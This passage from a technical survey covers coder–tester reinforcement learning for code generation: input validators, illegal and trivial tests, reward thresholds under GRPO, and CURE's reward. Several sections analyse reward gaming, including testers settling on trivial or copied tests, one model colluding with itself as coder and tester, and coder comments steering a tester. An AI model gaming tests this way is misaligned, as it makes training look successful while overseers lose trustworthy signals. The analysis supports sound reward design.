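Wang, Liu and colleagues built a fuller procedure for CodeContests+. One model reads the problem and writes a generator, a program that produces test inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it at different sizes and on special cases. A second model lists the constraints and writes the validator. When an input breaks a constraint, the validator reports which one, and the first model revises the generator until every input passes. A trusted solution then supplies the expected outputs.

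The researchers also ran their validators on the older CodeContests dataset, whose builders had made new tests by altering existing ones. Only 67.1 percent of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. The researchers also checked the old tests against 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions, so a coder gets almost no reward on these problems whatever it writes. The two main causes of the wrong rejections were illegal inputs and missing checkers for problems with several right answers.

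They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each dataset and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. The new tests raised the score from 95.8 to 96.5 percent on easy problems, 78.6 to 81.2 on medium ones and 32.9 to 34.0 on hard ones. The new tests also have better coverage and proper checkers, so legal inputs can explain only part of this modest gain.

Validators contain errors too. If a model understands the constraints but codes them incorrectly, the validator may reject legal inputs. Running it on the sample inputs in the problem statement often exposes this error. The samples don't reveal an overlooked constraint, because they are all legal and the validator accepts them. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic check for overlooked constraints.

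The published example validator accepts inputs that the problem forbids. The task is to colour maps so that neighbouring countries have different colours. An input may hold at most 35 maps, and no two countries may overlap. The validator, about 200 lines of C++, never counts the maps. It detects overlap by looking for a corner of one country strictly inside another or for borders that cross, so it accepts two countries with identical borders.

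### The running example with a validator

For the largest-sum problem, a validator takes four lines of Python:

```python
def legal(x):
    return (type(x) is list
            and 1 <= len(x) <= 100
            and all(type(v) is int for v in x))
```

Let L(x) be 1 if the validator accepts input x and 0 otherwise. A reward for a test T with input x can then require a legal input, a correct answer and a failing candidate all at once:

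R(T) = L(x) · E(C*, T) · (1/M) Σⱼ [1 − E(Cⱼ, T)]

Shi and colleagues define a successful attack on a program by the same three conditions. The table shows each test's reward under three existing rules, before and after adding the validator. For TCS, the target is a wrong program that fails on negative lists and crashes on an empty list.

| Test | Legal input? | UTRL discrimination | Code-A1 | TCS stage 2 |
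|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial) | yes | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| B (discriminating) | yes | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.625 → 0.625 | 1 → 1 |
| C (forbidden input) | no | 0.5 → 0 | 0.75 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| D (wrong answer) | yes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

C's reward drops to 0, and B now earns the most under every rule. If the four tests form one GRPO group, B's advantage rises from +0.30 to +1.73 under UTRL's rule and from +0.55 to +1.21 under Code-A1's. The values in the Code-A1 column apply only if an illegal test also loses its credit for validity. If the designer only stops C from running against the candidates, C still earns 0.5 for being "valid as written", the same as A.

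### Too loose and too strict

If the model that writes the validator omits the lower limit on length, so that the validator checks only that the list has at most 100 elements, C passes and its rewards return to what they were.

Suppose the model takes "integers" to mean non-negative integers. The validator rejects B, along with every other list of negative numbers. The buggy candidates are wrong only on those lists, so they pass every test the validator accepts. The tester can't earn a discrimination reward on this problem, and the coder gets no signal to fix the bug.

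Shi and colleagues found CodeContests+ validators that rejected valid inputs and others that accepted forbidden ones. In one problem, memory blocks have sizes 2^b, with b from 0 to 29. The validator required b to be at least 1, which excluded blocks of size 1, an obvious place for a bug. In another, 2,000 people can have at most 100,000 friendships, but the validator allowed about two million, the most that 2,000 people can form. A correct program designed for 100,000 friendships could time out on such an input.

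A validator that is too loose does more immediate harm than one that is too strict, because it pushes the coder away from correct programs, while a strict one only reduces the information the coder gets. But excessive strictness is easier to miss during training, because every test that gets through is good. Legal inputs, such as the samples in the problem statement, can reveal a validator that is too strict, but detecting one that is too loose requires deliberately illegal inputs.

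Some designers accept that a few illegal tests will get through and try to reduce their effect. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, filter inputs with validators and then give partial credit. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passed. This doesn't help on the suite A, B and C, because the four correct candidates that crash and the two buggy ones all earn 0.067. Partial credit does help if every candidate fails the illegal test, because the other tests still rank them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score slightly, from 67.84 to 68.39.

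### Attacking the validator

CodeHacker tests the validator before using it. A model reads the constraints and the validator's code, then proposes one illegal input that the validator might accept and one unusual legal input, such as a list of the minimum length, that it might reject. If either attack works, a model rewrites the validator with the failed case in its prompt. This repeats until no attack has succeeded for a fixed number of consecutive rounds.

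This method is weak because the attacking model also decides which inputs are legal. If it misreads the problem statement, the loop can change a correct validator into a wrong one, and if both models misread it in the same way, the loop won't catch the error. Shi and colleagues have a second model audit the proposed cases for checkers, but the published loop for validators has no such step. They did review every modified validator and checker by hand, and had to write or patch them themselves in fewer than 5 percent of cases, mostly on hard problems. A constraint such as "the graph has a path that visits every node exactly once" can be harder to check than the problem is to solve.

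With the repaired validators, Shi and colleagues measured the share of legal tests in four datasets over the same 2,000 problems. It was 71.41 percent for CodeContests, 81.84 for TACO, 97.32 for HardTests and 99.66 for CodeContests+. This order fits how the datasets were built. The CodeContests builders altered existing inputs blindly, the TACO builders had a model write inputs directly, HardTests uses generator programs, and CodeContests+ adds validators. But these figures only show whether illegal tests got in. They don't show whether a validator wrongly rejected legal edge cases, since the tests it accepted could still all be legal.

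Illegal tests can also make a test suite look better than it is. On 1,000 problems that need special checkers, removing the remaining illegal inputs from CodeContests+ lowered the share of wrong programs caught from 82.18 to 82.08 percent, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. The share of correct programs accepted rose from 95.34 to 95.50 percent. Repairing the checkers then raised it to 96.62 percent, so better checkers helped more than better validators in this dataset, which already had validators.

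A tester in training puts more pressure on a validator than CodeHacker's loop does, because it may write many thousands of tests and is rewarded for any illegal input that passes the validator and breaks correct programs. The 0.34 percent rate of illegal inputs in CodeContests+ is therefore probably a poor guide to what a trained tester would find.

### Proving that a generator stays legal

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) prove that a generator can't produce an illegal input, whereas a validator checks each input after it is produced. Each of their 1,006 contest problems has a precondition, a formal statement of what inputs must satisfy. A model writes a generator and a proof that all the generator's outputs meet the precondition. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks the proof before anyone runs the generator. In the running example, a generator that picks a length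 between 1 and 100 could pass, but one that might pick 0 would fail.

The guarantee holds only if the precondition is correct. Two experts reviewed each precondition and found that 14 of the 1,006 needed correction. They initially disagreed on 13, all of which were wrong, so a single reviewer would probably have missed some. The 1.4 percent error rate is low, but it may be higher in other settings, because here experts were checking short formal statements and contest problems usually state their limits.

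The proof also doesn't show that the inputs vary. A generator that returns [1, 2, 3] every time would pass. The researchers therefore ask for several generation modes, including some aimed at likely mistakes, and measure the result separately. There were 246 tests per problem on average, and they ran 99.6 percent of the lines in the verified solutions.

The main obstacle to using this method in a coder–tester game is that it excludes many problems. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and kept 1,006 for their benchmark. They excluded most of the others because they had features or data structures that the method couldn't handle, and 354 more failed during verification. Verification required proving whole solutions correct, which is harder than proving that a generator stays within limits, so a designer who needs only generators could probably cover more problems.

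### Illegal inputs when most programs are correct

The clearest evidence that illegal inputs matter comes from *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026). Xie, Xie and colleagues gave five coding agents the statement and one reference solution for each of 106 problems from AtCoder, another contest site, and asked them for tests that would break wrong programs. They then ran the agents' tests on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder's official tests had accepted.

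A vote among eight accepted solutions determined each expected output. A model wrote an input validator for each problem from the statement alone. The researchers used a validator only if it accepted every official test input and rejected an empty one. The audit certified 906 accepted submissions as buggy. Without the validators, it would have wrongly flagged another 1,094, which failed only on inputs that the problem forbids.

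In a later check covering 103 of the problems, only 0.08 to 3.79 percent of each agent's inputs were illegal. But when nearly all the programs under test are correct, they seldom fail a legal test, while one illegal input can make many of them fail at once. This also applies to a coder late in training, when legal tests earn the tester almost nothing under a failure-share reward but illegal ones can still earn a lot. The agents in the check were not rewarded for illegal inputs, as a tester in training would be.

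Xie, Xie and colleagues also tested the validators directly. A model from a different family, which had not seen the validators, broke official inputs in 354 ways, for example by cutting them short. It also wrote 62 well-formed but illegal inputs, such as a tree containing a loop. The validators accepted none of them. This is good evidence that the validators catch formatting errors, but with only 62 well-formed cases, their true error rate on illegal inputs of that kind could still be close to 5 percent.

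The researchers regard a strict validator as harmless because it only makes them undercount bugs. That is reasonable for an audit, but in training the coder will keep producing bugs that no admissible test can expose.

### Functions with no written constraints

Ordinary functions seldom come with a list of legal inputs. Xie, Xie and colleagues have not extended their audit to tasks that lack accepted solutions, and a validator written from a vague description would partly be a guess. The simplest fix is to add the missing rule to the problem. A designer can specify that the list is never empty, which the validator can then check. Alternatively, the designer can require the function to raise an error on an empty list, which makes the input legal and C an ordinary wrong answer.

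If nobody can settle what the problem allows, disagreement between independently written correct programs is a useful warning. The six correct candidates in the running example disagree on the empty list. However, a comparison that ignores failed runs can miss such disagreement. For a second set of problems, the audit ran three accepted solutions and took the expected output from the runs that succeeded, provided at least two did and their outputs agreed. Applied to three of the six correct candidates, that rule would keep C whenever the three included both that return 0, which happens for 4 of the 20 possible choices. The audit's validator would still catch C. Without a validator, the designer should require all three programs to succeed, although this also discards legal inputs that expose a crash in one of them.

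Another option is to ignore crashes and count only wrong outputs when it is unclear whether an input is legal. C would then earn 0, since every candidate that returns a value for an empty list returns 0. But this rule would miss real bugs, since 44 of the 589 bugs that one agent found in the audit were crashes. It would also still penalize a correct program that returned something else for an empty list, such as minus infinity. The case for ignoring timeouts is stronger. The audit excluded them from all its bug claims because nobody could determine how much slowness the problem setters had meant to allow.

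When a function is part of a larger program, the values its callers pass are a sensible first definition of legal input. A validator built from those values will tend to be too strict, because it may reject an important edge case that no caller has sent yet.

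## Tests that every solution passes

Test A asserts that [1, 2, 3] gives 6. It passes every check described so far because its input is legal and its answer is right, but the coder learns nothing from it.

Trivial tests do little harm alongside a discriminating one, because GRPO's normalisation cancels them just as it cancels a false test that every candidate fails. They do harm when the tester stops writing tests like B, which two incentives could encourage. A reward for valid tests makes easy tests the safer choice, and a model that acts as both coder and tester may recover as coder the reward it loses by writing easy tests.

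### When the safe test pays more

Code-A1 gives the tester half its reward for validity. Until the system has stored earlier failures for a problem, the other half is for tests that the candidate fails. A earns 0.5 and B earns 0.625, but B earns only 0.125 if the tester gets the answer wrong. If the tester gets B right with probability p, B earns 0.125 + 0.5p on average, so it is worth writing instead of A only if p is at least 0.75.

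More generally, let α be the weight on validity, f the share of candidates that fail B, and q the chance that the tester gets A right. A earns αq and B earns αp + (1 − α)f, so B pays at least as well when

p ≥ q − f · (1 − α)/α

At α = 0.5 this reduces to f ≥ q − p, so a hard test has to break a share of the candidates at least as large as its loss in accuracy.

The table gives the lowest p at which B is worth writing, assuming the tester always gets A right. In the UTRL column, B replaces one trivial test in a suite of 12 and catches bugs that the other 11 miss.

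| Share of candidates that fail B | Code-A1, no stored failures | Code-A1, with stored failures | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.60 |

Each column rises as the coder improves, because fewer candidates fail B while the risk of a wrong answer stays the same. Lee and colleagues saw the reward for difficulty shrink in this way. Their discrimination reward was 0.626 after the first round of tester training, fell to 0.375 after they trained the coder against that tester, and recovered only to 0.447 after a second round of tester training.

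Stored failures make Code-A1's threshold stricter. When they are used, the difficulty reward is half of (pass rate on the stored tests − pass rate on the new tests + 1), so breaking a candidate adds half as much to the difficulty reward as it does without them.

UTRL's threshold is far lower because validity has a weight of only 0.15, divided among at least 12 tests. With 12 tests, one valid test adds 0.0125 to the reward, while breaking a quarter of the candidates adds 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125. UTRL discards B if its answer is wrong, but writing B still gives a higher expected reward if the tester gets the answer right at least 6% of the time.

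### GRPO changes the threshold

The thresholds above compare average rewards, whereas GRPO compares samples within a group and rescales the differences. Suppose a group holds seven A tests and one B test, each run against all eight candidates. If B's answer is right, B earns 0.625 against 0.5 for the others and gets an advantage of +2.65. If the answer is wrong, B earns 0.125 and gets −2.65. The loss in reward is three times the gain, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the two advantages equal in size. So while B is rare, training makes it more common whenever p is above 0.5.

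When four of the eight tests are B, the threshold is about 0.66, and in very large groups it reaches the 0.75 given by the simple calculation. A tester that labels B correctly 60 percent of the time should therefore settle on a mixture of A and B.

This helps less as the coder improves, because more groups contain no candidate that B can break. In those groups, a correct B earns the same as A, while a wrong B still gets −2.65. If 5 percent of the coder's candidates fail B, only about a third of groups of eight contain one that does, and the threshold for a rare B returns to 0.75.

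### How often testers get hard answers right

Li and colleagues report enough to estimate p for their 7-billion-parameter tester, ATGen. Without the adversarial coder, 46.87 percent of its inputs broke the target program, and 34.02 percent of its tests both broke the program and had the right answer, so it had the right answer for about 73 percent of the breaking inputs. With the adversarial coder, the figure was about 75 percent. Both estimates are close to Code-A1's threshold of 0.75.

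But the threshold depends on the gap between q and p, which is very small in this data. The tester without the adversarial coder was right on about 71 percent of the inputs that did not break the program. Its reward counted an attack only if the answer was correct, so it presumably learned to choose breaking inputs that it could also label. An untrained model has a larger gap. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, lost about 16 points of output accuracy when Prasad and colleagues asked it for tests that break a given program. With a gap of that size and α = 0.5, a hard test must break at least 16 percent of the candidates to be worth writing. The incentive to write trivial tests is therefore probably strongest when a weak tester faces a strong coder.

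### Letting the tester see the code

The thresholds also assume that the tester can't distinguish a buggy candidate from a correct one. A white-box tester sometimes can, and then f is its estimate of the chance that this particular candidate fails B. If the tester detects the bug that B exposes, f is close to 1, and under Code-A1's rule without stored failures B earns at least 0.5 even when its answer is wrong. If the tester detects that the candidate is correct, B can't earn more than A.

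Such a tester does best by writing B for buggy candidates and A for correct ones. The coder loses nothing, because the correct candidates would have passed B anyway.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of white-box access by hiding the candidate's code from the tester, using their 1.5-billion-parameter models. The coder scored 72.69 percent on HumanEval+ when the tester could see the code and 68.66 percent when it could not. Access to the code raised the coder's scores less on the other two benchmarks, by 0.3 points on MBPP+ and 1.5 on BigCodeBench. Without the code, the tester's combined score, which multiplies test accuracy by the share of injected bugs that its valid tests catch, fell from 7.14 to 5.59 percent. Wang and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, so the size of the HumanEval+ gain is uncertain, but all the coding and testing scores were lower without the code.

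Code-A1 could lose some of this advantage because, to save compute, it updates the tester on only one of the eight groups of test suites for each problem, the one whose rewards vary most. Suppose that half the tests in every group are like A and half like B, and that the tester labels B correctly 30 percent of the time. Against a buggy candidate, the 15 percent of tests that are correctly labelled Bs earn 1 and the rest earn 0.5. Against a correct candidate, the 35 percent that are mislabelled Bs earn 0 and the rest earn 0.5. The rewards vary more in the group for the correct candidate, so the system tends to pick that group, which trains the tester only to avoid hard tests. Above p = 0.5, the system tends to pick the group for the buggy candidate instead. A designer with a weak tester could choose only among the groups whose candidates failed at least one valid test.

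### Choosing the weight on validity

Wang and colleagues varied α for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. They found the best coder and the best tester at 0.5.

At α = 0 the tester earned reward only for difficulty. Its outputs became more random and training became unstable. It did not produce tests like D, because the reference solution corrected every wrong answer before the test ran. The combined test score ended at 3.94 percent, slightly above the original model's 3.63 percent and below the 4.35 percent of a version trained only to imitate human-written tests. Wang and colleagues argue that, without a reward for correct answers, the tester found hard inputs by chance and did not learn a pattern.

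At α = 1, the tester earned reward only for validity and converged on trivial tests. The coder's programs passed nearly all of them, which inflated its training reward, but the tests gave it too little signal to improve. Judged by the coder's reward alone, the run would have appeared to be going well.

The break-even formula suggests that no single weight suits a whole run. Solved for α, the condition for writing B is

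α ≤ f / (f + q − p)

With q = 1 and p = 0.6, the highest workable weight is 0.38 when a quarter of the candidates fail B, and 0.11 when one in twenty does. The tester's accuracy also improves during training, which raises the limit again. Wang and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 throughout without a collapse. The most likely reason is white-box access.

Lee and colleagues' validity-only run, described earlier, did much less damage. It lasted only 50 steps, and UTRL's rule still required 12 valid tests for full marks, so the tester had to vary its tests somewhat.

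Another experiment in Code-A1 roughly indicates how much worse a coder does when trained on weak tests. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter coder on fixed sets of tests from different sources.

| Source of the fixed tests | Coder's average on three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 51.21 |
| Tester before any training | 55.40 |
| Tester trained to imitate human tests | 56.22 |
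| Human-written tests | 56.23 |
| Tester trained in Code-A1 | 56.75 |

Tests from the untrained tester gave the coder three quarters of the gain that the best tests did. A tester that drifts toward easy tests therefore wastes much of its own training, but the coder may lose only a point or so as long as some of the tests still catch errors. These were small models with many basic errors left to fix, and a stronger coder would probably lose more.

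### Short suites and copied examples

A tester can also reach high validity by writing fewer tests, so UTRL's validity reward has a floor of 12 tests. When Lee and colleagues removed this floor, the tester ended up writing only two or three basic tests, copied from the examples in the problem statement. This is a little surprising, because validity has so little weight in the reward. Two copied examples would earn 0.15 for validity, while a suite of 12 with 60 percent valid tests would earn 0.09. The longer suite should still earn more in total if its extra tests catch even 8 percent more of the candidates, so presumably they caught fewer than that. The coder solved only 15.3 percent of the evaluation problems in one attempt even after training, so many of its early programs probably failed the basic examples too. In the first round, 50 steps of training raised the discrimination reward by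 only about 0.02, which also suggests that harder tests would have helped little then.

Code-A1 fixes the number of tests instead. The tester is prompted to write eight tests, the system evaluates five, and a repeated test counts as invalid. Wang and colleagues chose a fixed number to stop the tester from converging on a single test or writing a great many so that some succeed. But five different trivial tests, such as the sums of [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 4], still earn full marks for validity.

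Xu and colleagues describe TCS's ban on copied examples as deliberately conservative, and a tester can get past it by changing one number in an example. Their main safeguard is the reference solution, which rejects tests with wrong answers but not easy tests, so TCS relies on its second stage to discourage easy tests. The TCS tester writes one test per call. Xu and colleagues would prefer several, for efficiency, but they expect a tester to game the obvious rewards for a suite, such as the number or share of correct tests.

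Good tests can also duplicate one another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, observe that each additional generated test tends to find fewer new faults, and that many tests are redundant. They train their tester to find more faults rather than write more tests. Li and colleagues used ATGen's tests to choose among several programs for the same problem. With 10 tests the chosen program was correct 35 percent of the time, and adding more tests made no difference. They attribute this plateau to a reward given for one bug-revealing test at a time. UTRL's discrimination reward handles duplicates better, because a second test for the same bug does not increase it.

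### Dropping tests that nobody fails

The most direct fix is to penalise or replace any test that every candidate passes. *ACE* labels such tests undesirable and trains the tester to write fewer of them. It labels a test desirable if some candidates, but not all, crash or time out on it. The motivation is that once a coder is moderately good, its programs pass most of the tests whose answers a tester can work out. The paper's evidence is a plot of the coder's accuracy over training rounds, which can show a plateau but not its cause.

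*CoSPlay* (2026) applies the idea without training. One model writes a pool of programs and tests for a problem and improves both over several rounds. It replaces tests that don't separate the programs and repairs programs using the test with the highest pass rate below 1. In the running example, the pass rates are 1 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D, so this rule picks B. The rule works here because most of the candidates are correct.

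Under such rules, a test can look trivial only because the coder is doing well. If all eight candidates were correct, they would all pass B, and a rule based only on pass rates would treat B the same as A. Penalising B at that point trains the tester to stop writing the test that would catch the bug if it came back. A designer can avoid this by also running each test on some programs that are known to be wrong.

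### Planting bugs

*TestSmith* takes that approach throughout the tester's training. The tester's reward comes from synthetic bugs, some made by mechanical edits to the program's syntax tree, such as changing an operator, and some written by a language model. They include logic errors, boundary mistakes, type errors and missing cases. Because the supply of bugs doesn't depend on a coder, the reward for difficulty remains available.

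TestSmith also subtracts reward for a test that fails on correct code. This discourages false answers but makes hard tests riskier. Suppose a test earns 1 for catching the planted bug and loses c if correct code fails it. A trivial test earns 0, so a hard test that would catch the bug is worth writing only if the tester's probability p of giving the right answer is at least c/(1 + c). If the penalty equals the reward, the tester needs to be right at least half the time. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 0.75, the same as Code-A1's.

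The training starts with single functions that have changed operators, moves to single functions with bugs written by a language model, and ends with repository tasks that involve several files. On 500 held-out problems, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Pass@5, a measure of test accuracy, from 56.50 to 74.19 percent, and the share of planted bugs it caught from 74.99 to 100 percent. The share of planted bugs caught can't show further progress now that it has reached 100 percent, and it doesn't measure how well the model catches a coder's own mistakes.

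Li and colleagues have evidence that the difference matters. ATGen normally gets its hard programs by sampling ordinary attempts at a problem and keeping a wrong one that passes the tester's current test. For comparison, they asked the code generator to write a subtly flawed program on purpose. The example in the prompt is a program that should add two integers but prints 0 unless the first is below 5, a mistake that nobody trying to solve the problem would make.

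| Source of the hard programs | When the system replaces a program | Output accuracy (%) | Right answer and breaks the program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mistakes | always | 74.97 | 34.57 |
| Natural mistakes | only if the tester already breaks it | 74.09 | 36.22 |
| Deliberate bugs | always | 70.47 | 30.73 |
| Deliberate bugs | only if the tester already breaks it | 76.28 | 32.71 |

Deliberate bugs lowered the share of usable tests by three to four points in both settings. The last row had the highest accuracy of the four. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the artificial bugs were hard to find, so the tester focused on the accuracy reward, which it could earn without finding any bugs.

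Their reward formula supports this. Accuracy and attack have equal weight, so a trivial test with a certain answer earns 1. A hard test earns p(1 + s) on average, where p is the chance that its expected answer is correct and s is the chance that its input breaks the program. It is therefore worth writing only if p ≥ 1/(1 + s), which is 0.5 if the input is sure to break the program and 0.83 if it does so one time in five. The third row doesn't fit, because deliberate bugs also lowered the accuracy there. The retreat to safe tests appeared in one of the two comparisons, while the loss of usable tests appeared in both.

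### One model in both roles

The other incentive toward easy tests is collusion, and Wang and colleagues give it as their main reason for using two models. They argue that a single model that can see its own candidate solutions will write trivial tests, because the reward for code that passes makes up for the penalty for weak tests.

Adding the two rewards shows what there is to gain. Let P be the share of tests passed and v the share of valid ones. Under Code-A1's rule without stored failures, the sum is

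αv + (1 − α)(1 − P) + P = αv + (1 − α) + αP

so for any α above 0, the total rises when tests get easier. In the running example with α = 0.5, A brings in 0.5 for the tester and 1 for the average candidate, a total of 1.5. B brings in 0.625 and 0.75, a total of 1.375, even if the tester is certain of the answer.

How the designer assigns credit determines whether training acts on this total. GRPO compares a test suite only with other suites written for the same prompt. If each suite's reward is the tester's reward alone, the coder's gain never enters the suite's advantage, even though both roles share the same weights. Easy tests raise the coder's rewards for every candidate in the group, but GRPO subtracts the group average. Collusion requires the coder's reward to affect the credit the tests receive. This happens if the designer rewards the tester when solutions pass, or if the model writes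 a program and its tests in one answer and gets a single score for both.

With white-box access, the tester reads the coder's code, so training could also favour candidates whose comments or layout lead the tester to write weaker tests. This could happen even if the two don't share a model. Stripping comments before the tester sees the code would remove part of this risk. None of the coder–tester experiments described here has tested for this effect.

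Code-A1 doesn't show collusion happening. The work that Wang and colleagues cite for it, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues (2024), concerns models that tamper with their own rewards, not coder–tester training. Their own single-model baseline was black-box precisely to prevent collusion, so the run that would have tested the claim is missing. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models:

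| Design | Tester sees the code | Coder's average on three benchmarks (%) | Combined test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | no | 55.88 | 6.76 |
| One model | yes | not run | not run |
| Two models | no | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Two models | yes | 56.95 | 7.14 |

Without access to the code, two models did slightly worse than one. The comparison is imperfect because the single-model baseline ran every candidate against every suite, while the two-model system gave each candidate its own suites. Still, the gain in this table comes from seeing the code, and the table doesn't show that separating the models helped by itself.

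The single model's tests weren't trivial either. At all three model sizes, its valid tests caught more injected bugs than those of Code-A1's separate tester. At 7 billion parameters, they caught 55.57 percent, against 53.14 percent for the separate tester. The single model's combined score was lower because more of its answers were wrong.

TCS uses one model that writes tests while looking at its own candidates, a combination that Code-A1 avoided. Generated tests never count toward the coder's reward, which prevents collusion without a second model. But TCS needs trusted tests for every training problem, which gives up the saving that makes a live tester attractive. For a designer who lacks trusted tests, two models are a reasonable precaution if the tester will see the code. Using one model with separate rewards and separate GRPO groups for each role takes less compute. This should be safe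 by the argument above, but the designer should still track how often known wrong programs pass the generated tests.

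## Judging tests when there is no reference solution

UTRL, Code-A1, ATGen and TCS all check a test's expected output by running a reference solution, but many programming problems come without one. The coder's candidate programs can partly replace it. If a problem has one right output for each input, correct programs agree on every legal input, while wrong programs tend to fail in different ways. So if the correct candidates all produce the output a test expects, the test is probably right, but it is hard to find out which candidates are correct.

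### Labelling candidates with trusted tests

CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 4,500 problems from CodeContests. As Liang and colleagues point out, CURE still relies on trusted tests, so it suits a dataset that has tests but no solutions.

CURE's tester has a narrower task than a tester that only attacks the coder. Its tests must identify the best of several programs, and CURE selects the one that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues worked out when this method selects the best program and based the tester's reward on the result.

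### When more tests help

Take one correct program and one wrong program, and run both on m generated tests. Three probabilities decide which one comes out ahead:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test has the right expected output.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The proof assumes that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. The correct program therefore gains a point on its rival when the test is right and the rival fails it, which happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the rival makes the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is

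μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

If μ is above zero, the correct program finishes ahead with probability at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows. If μ is below zero, the probability that the wrong program finishes ahead approaches 1 as tests are added. If μ is exactly zero, each program's probability of finishing ahead approaches one half.

In the running example, let E be the misconceived version of test B, "[-5, -2] gives 0", which only the two buggy candidates pass. The table shows three testers that draw each test at random from a small set. The last column is the margin from TCS.

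| Tester draws from | p_u | p_01 | p_00 | μ | TCS margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | +1/3 | 0 |
| A, B, E | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, E | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The first two testers are equally accurate, but only the first can identify the correct program. No program passes D, so D doesn't change the ranking, but each E cancels out a B.

The useful part of the theorem is the sign of μ, because the exponential bound is very loose at realistic sizes. With 16 tests from the first tester, the bound guarantees only a 20 percent chance of picking the correct program. The true chance is 99.8 percent, because the correct program is picked as soon as B appears once.

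The theorem also assumes independent tests, but a trained tester may write repetitive ones. In a comparison in *CoSPlay* (the method that improves programs and tests together without training), CURE's 14-billion-parameter model wrote accurate tests but relatively few distinct inputs.

### The stricter margin in TCS

Xu and colleagues require the counterexample rate δ to exceed the error rate α. In CURE's symbols, δ is p_u(1 − p_01) and α is 1 − p_u, so their margin is

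δ − α = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)

This is μ with p_00 set to 1. It treats every wrong test as a point for the wrong program, even a test like D that everybody fails. For the first tester in the table the margin is zero, so TCS's bound promises nothing although the correct program nearly always wins. (TCS's exponent has a 2 where CURE's has an 8. That comes from a looser step in CURE's proof, and the same inequality would give a 2 there as well.)

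CURE's condition looks much closer than TCS's to what happens in practice. After 100 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues measured p_01 at 36.5 percent and p_00 at 9.1 percent. At those rates, μ is positive once 12.5 percent of the tests are right, whereas TCS's margin requires 61 percent. Before training, the same model got only 27.8 percent of its tests right on LiveBench, one of their benchmarks, yet choosing among 16 programs with 16 of its own tests raised the share of problems solved from 36.4 to 51.7 percent. The thresholds use the trained model's error rates, though, and the untrained model's were probably worse.

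### The reward for each test

Let W be the number of wrong candidates in the batch. CURE's reward for a test is

R = −(number of wrong candidates that pass) + W · (1 if every correct candidate passes, otherwise 0)

If every correct candidate passes, the test counts as right and earns a point for each wrong candidate that fails. If any correct candidate fails, the test counts as wrong and loses a point for each wrong candidate that passes.

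| Test | Correct candidates that pass | Buggy candidates that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| B (discriminating) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | +2 |
| C (forbidden input) | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | −2 |
| D (wrong answer) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| E (shared wrong answer) | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | −2 |

B earns the most. C, which earned the most under UTRL's rule, now ties for last, and no input validator was needed. C is penalized only because four correct candidates crash on the empty list and so disagree with it.

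Test D earns the same reward as test A. This follows from the reward's purpose, since neither test changes which program comes out ahead. As a result, however, the reward does not discourage a tester from giving absurd answers unless its group also contains a better one.

The printed formula takes the product over all candidates, with a factor of zero for each wrong one, so the product is zero whenever the batch contains a wrong candidate. B would then earn 0, the same as D. The product presumably runs over only the correct candidates, which is how Wang and colleagues describe the same quantity when they test a simpler reward.

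CURE's reward also gives the tester less incentive to choose safe tests than Code-A1's. An attempt at B earns +2 if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it earns 0 when no candidate shares the mistake and −2 when both buggy candidates do. If s is the probability that a wrong answer matches the buggy candidates' answer, attempting B has a higher expected reward than writing A when the tester's probability p of being right is above s/(1 + s). That threshold is at most 0.5, whereas Code-A1's starts at 0.75 in this example.

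By contrast, the prompt tells the model to start from an input it can reliably handle, and to redesign the input if it is unsure of the output. Three of the sample tests that Wang and colleagues published from their trained 14-billion-parameter model have correct answers, but a simple wrong program passes each of them. One problem asks how many devices you can test when each test drains every later battery by one. The model's test uses the input [1, 0, 2, 0, 3], for which the correct answer is 3. A program that ignores the draining and counts the non-zero batteries also returns 3, yet it fails the example in the problem statement.

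### Results of CURE

Training improved the tests far more than the programs. Across the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points on average, and the share of correct programs by 5.3. The share of problems solved by using 16 tests to choose among 16 programs rose by 9.0. On Codeforces problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7 to 82.3 percent, and its share of correct programs from 7.3 to 12.1 percent.

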